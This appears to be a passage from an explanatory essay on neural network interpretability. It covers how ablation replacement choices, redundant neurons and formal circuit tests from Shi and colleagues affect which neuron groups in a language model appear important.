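Suppose all three neurons affect the output equally strongly for each unit of change. Setting them to zero makes the first look most important, although it contributes nearly the same amount to every answer. Replacing their values with their averages picks out the subtraction neuron. Replacing them with their values on the alternative problem picks out the neuron for singular subjects and misses the subtraction neuron, because both problems require subtraction. None of these results is wrong, but a researcher who reports only "importance" leaves out which replacement produced the result.

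*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) describes a clear case for the third method. A model should continue "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number of at least 73. Replacing 1973 with 1901 keeps the sentence's structure and subject but removes this constraint. Using activations from the second sentence can therefore show which parts of the model carry the constraint. Setting activations to zero might also damage the model's ability to produce a number at all.

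These methods can also disagree about groups. Shilov and colleagues replace ablated activations with zero, Arora and colleagues use averages in their main tests, and Han and colleagues use alternatives. This difference alone might change which groups they find. Repeating an ablation with a second replacement value would show whether a group's importance depends on that choice, without requiring a new search.

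### When removing a group changes nothing

Screening can also miss a group because another group does the same job. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. An input is either 0 or 1. Two neurons, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. Removing either neuron alone changes nothing because the other still carries the signal, but removing both fixes the output at 0.

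A test of sufficiency has the opposite problem. Either A or B alone preserves the output, so each looks like a complete explanation. Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't help, because A and B are equally small. Requiring a group to be both necessary and sufficient, as Shilov and colleagues do, rejects each neuron alone and accepts the pair. But this works only if the search includes the pair as a candidate. If a clustering method put A and B in separate groups, both groups would appear useless.

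Attribution can also miss redundant neurons. When two such neurons are both on, slightly decreasing one may hardly affect the output, so both gradients are close to zero and neither neuron ranks highly. Screening by attribution can therefore exclude a redundant group before anyone tests it.

Switching neurons on reveals effects that are hidden when they are switched off. If the input is 0, forcing either A or B to 1 changes the output to 1, which shows that both neurons affect the output. In a large network, the backup may operate only in certain contexts, and finding the interventions that expose it remains an open problem.

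### Formal tests of a circuit

Shi and colleagues turned the usual claims about circuits into statistical tests. Their circuits consist of connections between attention heads and whole feed-forward parts, but the tests can also be stated for a group of neurons:

| Test | What a neuron group would have to do |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | With the rest of the tested part removed, the model does better than the intact model on about half the examples and worse on the other half |
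| Independence | With the group removed, the model's score on an example is unrelated to the intact model's score |
| Minimality | Removing any member changes the score more than removing an irrelevant neuron that the researcher has added |

Of the six published circuits tested, only the two synthetic ones, whose mechanisms were written into the model by hand, passed all three tests. None of the four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models passed the equivalence test. The circuit for repeating earlier text passed the other two tests, and one for completing descriptions of computer functions passed only minimality. The circuits for identifying indirect objects and for comparing years passed none.

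The circuits may still have value despite these failures. Shi and colleagues found them far from random, and the equivalence test is very strict. If a circuit's preference for the right answer is 0.78 on every example and the whole model's is 0.80, the circuit fails because it scores lower every time, even though the difference is small. The test can also be too lenient. A circuit that is much better than the model on half the examples and much worse on the rest would pass. A poor circuit might also pass if it is tested on few examples, because passing means only that the data did not show a difference.

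For this reason, the researchers also offer more flexible tests that compare a circuit with random ones. In the sufficiency test, the user chooses how to draw the random circuits and what share of them the candidate must beat, which makes the difficulty of the comparison explicit. For a neuron group, a researcher could first draw random neurons, then draw only from neurons with equal attribution, and report both results.

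The independence test would require a more precise claim about the "an" community. Without its six neurons, the model still predicted a word with a suitable meaning in the example with "crucial", so a score based on the whole prediction might still be related to the intact model's score. The group would then fail the test. A score based only on the preference for words that start with a vowel would test the group more fairly. A search that starts without a named task has no such score, so someone has to describe the group before applying this test.

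A minimality test would be harder for the same community to pass because of its redundancy. Each neuron might look unnecessary when removed alone, although removing L14 and L5 together does much more damage. Testing neuron groups for minimality would therefore require removing pairs and larger subsets as well as single neurons.
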